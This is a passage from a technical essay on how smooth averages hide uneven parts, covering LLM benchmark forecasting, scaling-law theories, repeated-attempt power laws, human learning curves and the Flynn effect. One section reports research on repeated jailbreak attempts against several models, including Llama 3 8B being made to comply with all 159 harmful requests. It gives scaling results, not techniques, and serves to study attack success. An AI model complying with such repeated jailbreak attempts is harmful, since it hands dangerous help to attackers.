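The closest published parallel compares successive versions of a model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam than MMLU with ten options per question, and asked each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. It did reliably better on 321 questions and reliably worse on 270. Most of the 2,000 questions showed no reliable change.

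Cacioli then sorted the questions by Llama 3's accuracy. Among those it had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Among those it had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes this asymmetry to regression toward the middle of the scale. The analysis also left out questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right, which exaggerates the effect because a question that Llama 3 never answered correctly could stay in only if Llama 3.1 sometimes did.

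Regression toward the middle did not explain all of the change, however. Llama 3.1 declined in physics and improved in law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 declined in law and improved in physics, psychology and economics. Regression does not depend on subject, so it cannot explain why the two families differed. The evidence is stronger for Llama than for Qwen, because when Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance alone could produce as many deteriorations as Qwen 3 showed.

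The safest conclusion about MMLU is that the models were still changing while their average score stayed flat. Some were probably learning enough to make new kinds of mistakes. The exact U-shaped and inverted-U trends are less certain until someone defines difficulty with separate models.

### A forecast tested on a model outside the sorting

Sorting questions by difficulty can help with prediction even if the plotted trends are partly artificial, as long as the forecaster checks the prediction against a model that wasn't used in the sorting. Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance did this in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025). They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters and used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest model's performance on eight benchmarks.

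Each small model answered every question 100 times. The resulting success rates, listed in order of model size, gave each question a profile, and Xu and colleagues grouped questions with similar profiles. With 100 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most 5 points, so random variation in a model's answers had little effect on the groups. They then fitted each group's accuracy with

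y(C) = g + (1 − g) exp(−aC^(−b) − c),

where C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b control how accuracy rises, and c keeps it from reaching 100%. They dropped groups whose small-model scores gave no usable trend, extended the curves for the rest, and used the relation between this subset and the full benchmark to forecast the total.

Grouping questions helps because accuracy depends on how losses are distributed as well as on their average. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 on one question and 3 on another. It gives the right answers probabilities of 90% and 5%, an average of about 48%. If the loss were 1.55 on both, the average loss would be the same, but the average probability would be only 21%. A single curve based on average loss misses this difference, and grouping similar questions keeps it small.

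With grouping, the average forecasting error was 1.55 percentage points, against 3.10 for the best method that fitted one curve to each benchmark. On MMLU-Pro it was 1.39 against 3.72. The advantage was smaller when Xu and colleagues applied the same groups to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. The average error was then 3.11 points against 3.95, and the largest single error was slightly larger with grouping. Each result comes from one target model, but sorting questions by that model's own answers can't explain the low errors.

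### Are averages easier to forecast than single tasks?

Finer groups helped Xu and colleagues, but other forecasters have done best with very broad averages. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models and used small ones to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. With C4, a collection of web pages, as the training text, their forecast of the average error over 17 tasks was off by 0.14% of its true value. On individual tasks, the forecasts were off by 15% to 80%.

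Averaging helps because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. The four individual forecasts that Gadre and colleagues report for C4 were off by 35% on average. If errors on 17 tasks were independent and of that size, averaging would leave an error of about 8.5% (35% divided by √17). The actual error was 0.14%, so luck probably contributed. The error was 2.94% for a model trained on a second collection of text and 0.05% for one trained on a third, but the 0.05% rose to 10.64% when the researchers left one mid-sized model out of the fit.

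The choice of tasks also made the average smoother. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 points. This excluded MMLU and other tasks on which small models still scored near chance, the tasks most likely to look emergent. They report that including such tasks does not invalidate their results, but the average with the tiny error covers only tasks that small models could already partly do.

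Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. The trend on the same task could also differ between research groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer options. MMLU scores improved in both, but the curves had different shapes.

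A wide average isn't always the steadiest measure either, because adding a subject reduces noise only if that subject measures something well enough. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares how well a benchmark separates models with how much its scores fluctuate at random, and reports a better ratio for a selection of 16 MMLU subjects than for all 57. Half of the 20 subjects with mistakes in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the worst ratios.

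How predictable a single task is also depends on what the forecaster knows. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a neural network on 56,143 results from BIG-Bench and used it to predict missing ones. Its predictions explained 94% of the variation on emergent tasks and 95% on the others. Modified arithmetic, a standard example of emergence, was among the five most predictable tasks. The training data usually included similar models' results on the same task, so the network could learn where performance jumped. When Ye and colleagues withheld whole model families and whole tasks together, the share explained across all tasks fell to 86%.

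Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also replaced a fixed curve with a neural network. Their network takes a model's accuracy during the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts accuracy for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Logistic curves fitted separately to each task were off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

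The 66 tasks appear to include each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, alongside nine other benchmarks, because the published averages match that count. The headline result is therefore mostly about MMLU. If MMLU counted as one task, the average error would be about 1.8 points for the network and 3.6 for the logistic curve, so the conclusion would hold. On MMLU alone, the network's average error was 2.02 points and the logistic curve's was 3.57, only slightly better than the 3.87 from always predicting the average accuracy in the training data. A version of the network given only past accuracies, without token probabilities, did almost as well as the full one, with an error of 2.11 points.

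These forecasts follow a model through its own training, which is easier than predicting a jump in a much larger model from small ones that all score at chance. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, offer one way to get information from a model that still fails a task. They give it an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict some of the right steps. Forecasts based on these measures had roughly half the error of existing methods when extended to 18 times as much training compute. This result provides some of the evidence Wei asked for in the dispute over arithmetic, by showing that a smoother metric can help predict the one people care about.

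Scores on single benchmarks can also be predictable if the forecast is for the best attainable score instead of a particular model's score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that 98% of models would not exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the old limit more often because developers were getting more out of the same compute. The test covered only compute levels found in both periods, so it shows that the limits were stable over time but not that they could have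 been extended to larger models.

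## Smooth totals made of uneven parts: training loss and repeated attempts

An average can stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions, as the MMLU difficulty groups may have done. An average that moves steadily can be just as poor a guide to its parts. A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers scale up training, and the share of problems left unsolved falls smoothly as a model gets more attempts. Both declines roughly follow power laws, in which each tenfold increase in one quantity divides the other by the same factor. But the curve for a single skill or problem can have a very different shape.

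### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why loss falls smoothly even though particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. They call these *quanta*, after Max Planck's packets of energy, because a model has either learned one or it hasn't. A well-trained model learns the most useful quanta first, and a larger model also learns less useful ones.

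Suppose that the k-th skill on the list matters for a share p_k of all predictions, where

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose too that each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

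L(n) = a + (b − a) × (the sum of p_k over all k > n) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

The loss above the floor a therefore falls as a power law, n^(−α). With α = 1, the first skill matters for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the hundredth for about one in 16,000. The skills still missing affect 5.8% of predictions after 10 skills have been learned, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. Each skill is learned all at once, but the later ones are needed so rarely that their effect can't be seen in the average loss.

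If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent, α. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls with training time as t^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. As the researchers used larger networks or more data, each subtask went from unlearned to learned at a rough threshold, while the average loss followed a power law. The task favours this result because a network that has found only two of the three bits still can't do better than guessing.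 The experiment therefore shows that steps can add up to a power law, but not that learning language involves such steps.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much smoother the total can be than its parts. They trained a network on 64 tasks of the same kind, each depending on two bits. The transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the median transition on a single task. The network also tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier, as the theory predicts.

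The smooth total doesn't show whether individual skills arrive in steps, though; that takes evidence about the skills themselves. If skills instead arrive gradually, so that a fraction exp(−t/t_k) of the k-th skill is still missing after t units of training, the loss follows the same power law in training time. Here t_k is the time at which the k-th skill would arrive in the stepwise version. With α = 1, the stepwise version has 5.8% of the reducible loss left when the model has learned ten skills, and 0.60% after a hundred times as much training. The gradual version has 5.4% and 0.54% left at the same two points. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a gradual theory, in which networks learn many quanta in parallel.

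### The loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for such evidence in seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary). They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which means that halving the loss takes roughly 4,200 times as many parameters. The largest model did not fit the curve.

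On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics, calling a token *monogenic* if predicting it depends on one quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on several. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sudden drop can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual improvement to many. They conceded that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation and said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption. Some of the sudden drops could also have been noise, since there was only one training run at each size.

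They then tried to find the quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter affects the loss. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same internal machinery for them. Many of the clusters made sense to a human reader, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence.

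If the theory is right, the sizes of the clusters should also follow a power law. The exponent α of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 when size is plotted against rank on log-log axes. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but it also agrees with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the test was weak. The clustering also assigned each token to a single quantum, although the researchers had just found that most tokens seemed to depend on several.

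*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds two objections. First, researchers have to discover the quanta after training and often can't interpret them. Second, the theory usually treats quanta as independent, but real skills often build on other skills. The original version is still in use. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to analyse how a more expressive architecture affects scaling, and keeps the assumption that each token depends on exactly one skill.

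In Minniti and colleagues' model, skills can depend on one another, and a network tends to learn a skill early if many examples need it and the skills it already has make it easy to learn. They tested this on 32 tasks that each combined two yes-or-no parts, one specific to the task and one shared by all of them. The answer was 0 only if both parts were 1. On one task, the network first learned the specific part. When that part was 0, the answer was certain, and when it was 1, the answer was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network still lacked half a bit of information on average. The loss stayed near that level until the network learned the shared part, then fell again. A task's loss curve can therefore have two steps because the network learns two subskills at different times, each abruptly.

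Which subskills a network uses may depend on its training data. When Minniti and colleagues gave a network simple tasks about as often as the more complex tasks that contained them, it learned the simple ones first. When the complex tasks came up five times as often, the network learned most of them first, apparently by a more direct route. The task definitions were the same in both cases, so a list of subskills based on them would have described one network better than the other.

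### A search for hidden steps

If predicting a token depends on several skills, even that token's loss curve combines their effects. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate these effects with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). Training changes all of a model's parameters at once. POLCA divides each change into movements along perpendicular directions and estimates how much each movement raised or lowered the loss on each token. The estimate is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved, with a correction for curvature. The researchers used the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive points in training. For each direction, they clustered tokens whose loss had changed similarly over time.

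The first test of POLCA used a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers already knew two of the subskills involved, which were getting the digit in each position and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but did not separate the sums with a carry. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51.4% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97.3% in the best cluster from POLCA.

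They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the largest change in the curve's slope came on average after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They repeated both measurements with other ways of dividing the loss.

| How the loss was divided | Share of carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 51.4% | 0% |
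| By single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Along the most curved directions (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Comparisons like these matter because a search can produce apparent breakthroughs from noise, just as sorting MMLU questions by difficulty can produce apparent trends. Suppose that the loss on each of 1,000 tokens changes 20 times during training, and that each change is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If an analyst sorts the tokens into 20 groups by when their loss fell most, each group's average curve will drop by about 1.9 standard deviations at that moment and hardly move otherwise. Every group will seem to have a breakthrough even though no token's loss has an underlying trend.

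The carry result is a useful check against this problem because POLCA did not use the carry labels to form its clusters. It is less impressive, however, because random directions account for most of the improvement over the undivided loss. This may be partly because dividing the loss along 50 directions produces many more clusters from which to pick the best. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and direction type that worked best on this same addition task.

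The random directions are a more convincing control for hidden breakthroughs, since they produced less than a tenth as many. But every curve has a point where its slope changes most, so the count measures when the changes happened, not how sudden they were. The evidence that they were sudden comes from the plotted curves, several of which drop clearly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens falls more smoothly.

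The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss had risen. Of the other 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand, and Wikipedia has no list of true subskills, like the carry labels, to check them against. The clusters are therefore better treated as candidates for further study than as established skills.

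### The same training with different random seeds

A single training run can't show whether a jump would happen again in the same place. Zhao and colleagues' small addition models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, depending on the random seed. The researchers found a similar split in two language tasks. For the first, they took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions.

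When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%, which is worse than guessing, because they failed to give valid answers. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a copy had learned the multiple-choice format. Every question requires this one subskill, so a model without it appears to know nothing about any of the 57 subjects.

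As in the addition experiments, the two groups remained when the metric was continuous, in this case the loss on MMLU answers (p < 0.001 in a test against a single group). But the loss on the training text had a smooth distribution with a single peak across 80 seeds, so that total alone would have given no reason to suspect two groups.

The second task was to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, and the test used sentences on which the two gave different answers. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Most of the larger models had settled on one rule or the other, while the smaller ones applied neither consistently. Comparing only average scores would miss this difference and suggest that the larger models were somewhat better at the same thing.

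Michaud and colleagues had suggested repeating runs to tell real jumps from noise. The jumps in these tasks were a mixture of both, since each model either had the ability or lacked it, but luck partly determined which models acquired it. Size still mattered in the addition experiments, where no one-layer model managed the longer sums, however wide it was. Very successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

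### Many attempts at many problems

The second regular curve appears when a model gets several attempts at each problem and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers had found that the average failure rate over a benchmark falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because failure on a single problem should fall exponentially. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls much faster than any power law once k is large.

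The two are compatible because a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems. The average chance of failure after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from p = 0 to p = 1, which is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Failure when p = 50% | Failure when p = 10% | Failure when p = 1% | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
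| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The average falls about tenfold with each tenfold increase in attempts, although no single problem behaves this way. The model solves most of the easy problems in the first few attempts, which leaves the harder ones. Once it has failed k times on each remaining problem, the next attempt solves 1/(k + 2) of them, which is 10% after eight failures and 1% after 98. In this example, the model's chance of solving any given problem is the same on the thousandth attempt as on the first, but someone who saw only the average might conclude that it falls with each attempt.

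Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general condition. Let f(p) be the density of problems whose chance of success on one attempt is p. If f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, where C and b are positive constants, then for large k the average failure is approximately

C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Under mild technical assumptions the reverse also holds, so a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this form near zero. The even spread is the case b = 1. If b is 0.5, very hard problems are more common, and a tenfold increase in attempts cuts failure only about threefold. The distribution of easy problems doesn't affect the exponent at all.

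They checked the explanation against earlier results from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to jailbreak several well-known models (to make them comply with harmful requests they should refuse). On each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as it must if attempts are independent. For most models, the distribution of success rates also had the long tail near zero that a power law requires.

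The exception was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for which the attackers' failure rate fell faster than a power law. The attackers had succeeded on all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate. This supports the explanation, which accounts for the exception as well as the usual pattern.

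### Forecasts from a few attempts

The condition also shows why it is hard to forecast from a few attempts. Suppose ten problems on a benchmark remain unsolved after 100 attempts each. If the chance of solving each problem is one in 1,000 per attempt, another 10,000 attempts per problem will almost certainly solve them all. If the chance is one in a million, the same number of attempts will probably solve none. The forecast depends on which chance is correct, but the first 100 attempts per problem provide little evidence about that.

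The usual method extends a straight line through the averages on a logarithmic plot. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates on individual problems, requiring it to match the share of problems with rates too low to measure. They then used the distribution to calculate the average for any number of attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the usual method's relative error or, equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. On the real results, the two methods gave similar exponents when both used all the data.

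This practical benefit of the finer grain depends on an assumption, because the forecaster's chosen formula determines the shape of the fitted distribution below the measurable range. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the method still works well when the formula is somewhat wrong. But the method couldn't detect a separate group of problems that the model will never solve, because after 100 attempts these look the same as problems with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt. For jailbreaks, the average can also be the wrong total to use. A developer worried about one especially dangerous request needs the curve for that request, which may approach certain success long before the average does.

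### Learning curves in psychology

Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier. People get faster at a task with practice, quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the participants' data in each of 15 experiments and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential curve every time. This "power law of practice" influenced several major theories of learning.

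The choice between the curves matters for such theories. On an exponential curve, each practice trial yields a constant share of the improvement still possible. On a power curve, this share shrinks with practice, as if people were gradually losing their ability to learn. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that when Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted the curves to each person separately in 2000, the exponential fit better in more than 80% of cases. Averaging across people had favoured the power curve because everyone improves early, while only the slow learners are still improving later.

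The same thing happens with forgetting. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports an experiment involving the human sense of balance. When the researchers fitted each person separately, a power curve's typical error was 31% larger than an exponential's. The difference almost disappeared when they fitted one curve to all 921 data points.

*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) re-analysed 17 data sets from the 2000 study with a method that corrects for flexibility, since the exponential might have won because it can fit many kinds of data. Exponential curves still fit best in 15. The other two, both from mental arithmetic, favoured a power curve, one of them only very slightly. In 13 of the 17, the best curve also included a slow start before the main improvement.

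One person's curve can still average over different tasks, so Evans and colleagues fitted separate curves to different test items, such as particular sums. They also examined an experiment on arithmetic with letters, where 71% of the practice series contained a sharp transition, as if the person had switched from counting to remembering the answer. In about half of all the series, people sometimes went back to the slow method after the switch, and even the exponential with a slow start fitted these series poorly.

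Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, reached a similar conclusion about transitions after analysing 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements. A series of connected power laws fitted these curves better than a single smooth one, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance often dropped briefly at a transition and then rose above its earlier level. Because the pieces were power laws, this result doesn't settle whether learning between transitions is exponential, but it is further evidence that the smooth average leaves out much of what individual learners do.

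### Parts given in advance and parts found afterwards

The splits by person and by problem are easier to trust than the clusters of tokens, because the participants and problems are set before anyone sees a result. Nobody can choose them for producing an interesting curve. The only parts of training loss defined in advance are single tokens, and predicting a token may draw on several skills at once.

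Researchers can test parts they identify afterwards by building a working model out of them. Minniti and colleagues did this for a small network that turned numerals into English words. They extracted 13 candidate skills from its training history and used them to build a simpler model, which chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. The simpler model became much worse when they removed the connections that passed information between skills. Those connections therefore matter in the simpler model, but the original network may still work differently.

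A more direct test would find clusters of tokens in one training run, then check whether the same tokens improve together in a run with a different random seed. Minniti and colleagues say researchers still need to check stability across runs on less structured tasks. The seed can change whether or when a model acquires an ability, so the test should look for tokens that improve together, even if they do so at a different point in training.

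## Rising IQ scores: one total or separate subtests

Average scores on intelligence tests rose from one generation to the next for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. It is the oldest well-measured case of a trend whose size depends on how broadly researchers define the ability.

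IQ is a relative scale. The makers of a test give it to a large sample, ideally one that represents the population, and set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. If people who take the same test decades later average 110, they scored two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the original sample.

Flynn traced the rise in American scores on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a set of ten subtests in use since 1947, in *Solving the IQ Puzzle*. The full-scale score, which combines the subtests, rose by about 18 points in 55 years. The gain was 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only about 3 points on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information (a test of general knowledge).

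The full-scale gain is also larger than the gain on a typical subtest, because of the way the scale works. People's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out across subtests, so people differ less in their averages than in their scores on any one subtest. If ten subtests each have a standard deviation of 15 and every pair has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their average is

15 × √((1 + 9r)/10).

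If the correlation between subtests is 0.4, for illustration, the standard deviation of the average subtest score is about 10. Test makers rescale it to 15, which increases the change between generations by the same factor. An average gain of 12 points per subtest then becomes a full-scale gain of almost 18.

### Rates by domain, and a recent reversal

The pattern also appears beyond the Wechsler tests. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, totaling almost four million people. Full-scale scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores on fluid tests, which pose reasoning problems that need almost no prior knowledge, rose by 0.41, and scores on spatial tests by 0.30. Scores on crystallized tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 0.21.

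When the rise ended also depends on the domain. Gains on crystallized tests fell to 0.04 points a year after 1987, while fluid scores were still rising by 0.22 points a year between 1985 and 2013.

More recent American results differ even in the direction of change. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) used answers that 394,378 adults gave to a free web survey between 2006 and 2018 in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*. They compared people of the same age in different years, then repeated the comparison adjusting for education and gender. The table gives the average yearly change for ages 18 to 60, in standard deviations. A yearly change of 0.02 is 0.3 IQ points, roughly the pace of the original Flynn effect.

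| Score | Years | Same age | Also adjusted for education and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the 35 original items | 2006–2018 | −0.013 | −0.023 |
| Matrix reasoning | 2006–2018 | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Letter and number series | 2006–2018 | −0.012 | −0.019 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.002 | −0.007 |
| Three-dimensional rotation | 2011–2018 | +0.030 | +0.013 |

Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023) reported a reversed Flynn effect in every category except one. This overstates the change in verbal reasoning, which was less than 0.02 a year at every age. The rise in rotation scores, the one exception, is also uncertain, because adjusting for education and gender more than halves it. Participants also chose to take the survey, so the trends may partly reflect who found the website each year.

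The adjusted total fell faster than any of its three parts. Stretching the scale accounts for some of this, as it did with the Wechsler gains. With equally weighted parts, though, stretching would account for the whole difference only if the parts were uncorrelated, which is unusual for reasoning tests. A change in the mix of items may also have contributed. Each person answered only a sample of the items, and the total was their average score on that sample. If later participants received a harder mix, the total would fall even if no ability had changed.

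### When the same score means something different

To interpret a rise in scores as a rise in ability, researchers need *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant across two generations if people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score whichever generation they belong to. In a simple model with one general factor, g, a person's score on subtest j is

x_j = τ_j + λ_j g + e_j,

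where λ_j is the subtest's loading (how strongly it depends on g), τ_j is the expected score of someone with g = 0, and e_j covers everything else, including error. If invariance holds and only g has changed, each subtest's gain is λ_j times the gain in g.

The Wechsler gains don't fit this. Flynn reports that Similarities and Information have nearly the same g loadings, but the gain on Similarities was 12 times as large. If both loadings were 0.8, a 24-point gain on Similarities would require g to rise by 30 points, while a 2-point gain on Information would require a rise of only 2.5.

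The scoring of Similarities suggests that people's sense of which answers are worth giving may also have changed. Flynn writes that a boy in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a boy in 2007 would say that both are mammals. The test gives full marks for the second answer and none for the first. The boy in 1900 may have known that both animals bear live young but thought it too trivial to mention. Non-invariance can also lower scores. Between 1984 and the early 2000s, American children's scores fell on a scale of daily living skills that still asked whether they could sew or hem clothes.

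In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) formally tested for invariance. They analysed Dutch results on an adult Wechsler test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), along with data from two earlier studies. They used multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits a model like the one above, usually with several underlying abilities, to two generations at once and checks whether the same τ and λ fit both. They concluded that invariance was untenable. Some subtests had a uniform bias, meaning that people from one generation scored a constant amount higher than equally able people from the other.

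The gains are therefore not simply gains in the general factor or in the narrower abilities the tests are supposed to measure. Since the bias affected only some subtests, part of the rise could still be a real gain in those abilities. The analysis doesn't identify the cause of the bias. Dworak and colleagues note that older research often compared different versions of a test, so a change in scores may come from the questions, the people or both.

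Studies also disagree about whether gains were larger on subtests that depend more on g. Some found that they were, some found the opposite, and some found no relationship. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on tests that depend less on g, but they assumed that crystallized tests depend on it most and fluid tests least. Flynn, however, counts Raven's Progressive Matrices, a fluid test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, among the tests that depend heavily on g. The answer therefore depends partly on how researchers classify the tests.

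### Did people become more intelligent?

If "intelligent" means a high full-scale score, Americans became much more intelligent. Taken literally, though, the trend implies that the average American in 1900 had an IQ of 50 to 70 by today's standards. Flynn doesn't believe that most of them had an intellectual disability, because people with one struggle with everyday life. He argues that their intelligence was "anchored in everyday reality" and that people who ask whether IQ gains are intelligence gains wrongly assume that the answer is the same for every skill.

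The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people became much better at classifying things and reasoning about abstract patterns, but only slightly better at the skills that Vocabulary, Information and Arithmetic measure. The size of the full-scale gain depends on the choice of subtests, though this doesn't make the gain an error. A battery of mostly knowledge tests would have shown a much smaller gain.

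Even a single subtest may be too broad. Between 1973 and 2000, American fourth and eighth graders gained the equivalent of almost 7 IQ points on national mathematics tests, but twelfth graders gained nothing. Flynn suggests that children were learning to calculate earlier without getting better at mathematical reasoning. The Wechsler Arithmetic subtest requires both skills. In one of his examples, four toys cost six dollars and the child must work out the cost of seven. A child who can divide and multiply on paper may still not see that the problem requires dividing and then multiplying. This hypothesis would explain why the younger pupils' gains in school mathematics did not show up in Arithmetic or last until the end of school.

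### One factor, several factors or a hierarchy

The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor in 1904, based on children's results in different school subjects. In his theory, each test score depends on this shared factor and on a second factor specific to that test. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave more than 50 tests to 240 volunteers and described the results with seven "primary mental abilities" instead, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory.

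The correlations alone could not settle the dispute. Suppose there are three verbal and three spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6, and a verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.3. A model without a general factor can reproduce this with verbal and spatial abilities that correlate at 0.5, if every test has a loading of √0.6 on its own ability. Tests of the same kind then correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6, and tests of different kinds at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

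A model with a general factor fits just as well. In this model, every test has a loading of √0.3 on the general factor and √0.3 on an independent verbal or spatial factor. Tests of the same kind share both factors, so they correlate at 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while tests of different kinds share only the general factor and correlate at 0.3.

Thurstone's abilities were correlated with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results and arranged abilities in three levels, with a general factor at the top, about eight broad abilities such as fluid and crystallized intelligence below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Many psychologists now use a version of this hierarchy. It lets a researcher choose the level that suits a question without claiming that the other levels are unreal.

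These models describe how people differ at one time, and abilities that are highly correlated then can still change separately over the years. Flynn compares the Wechsler subtests to sprinting and the high jump. People with springy legs tend to be good at both. But if young people come to find sprinting romantic and the high jump boring, sprint times will improve and jumps will not. The two events could still be strongly correlated among each year's athletes.

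### Choosing how many scores to report

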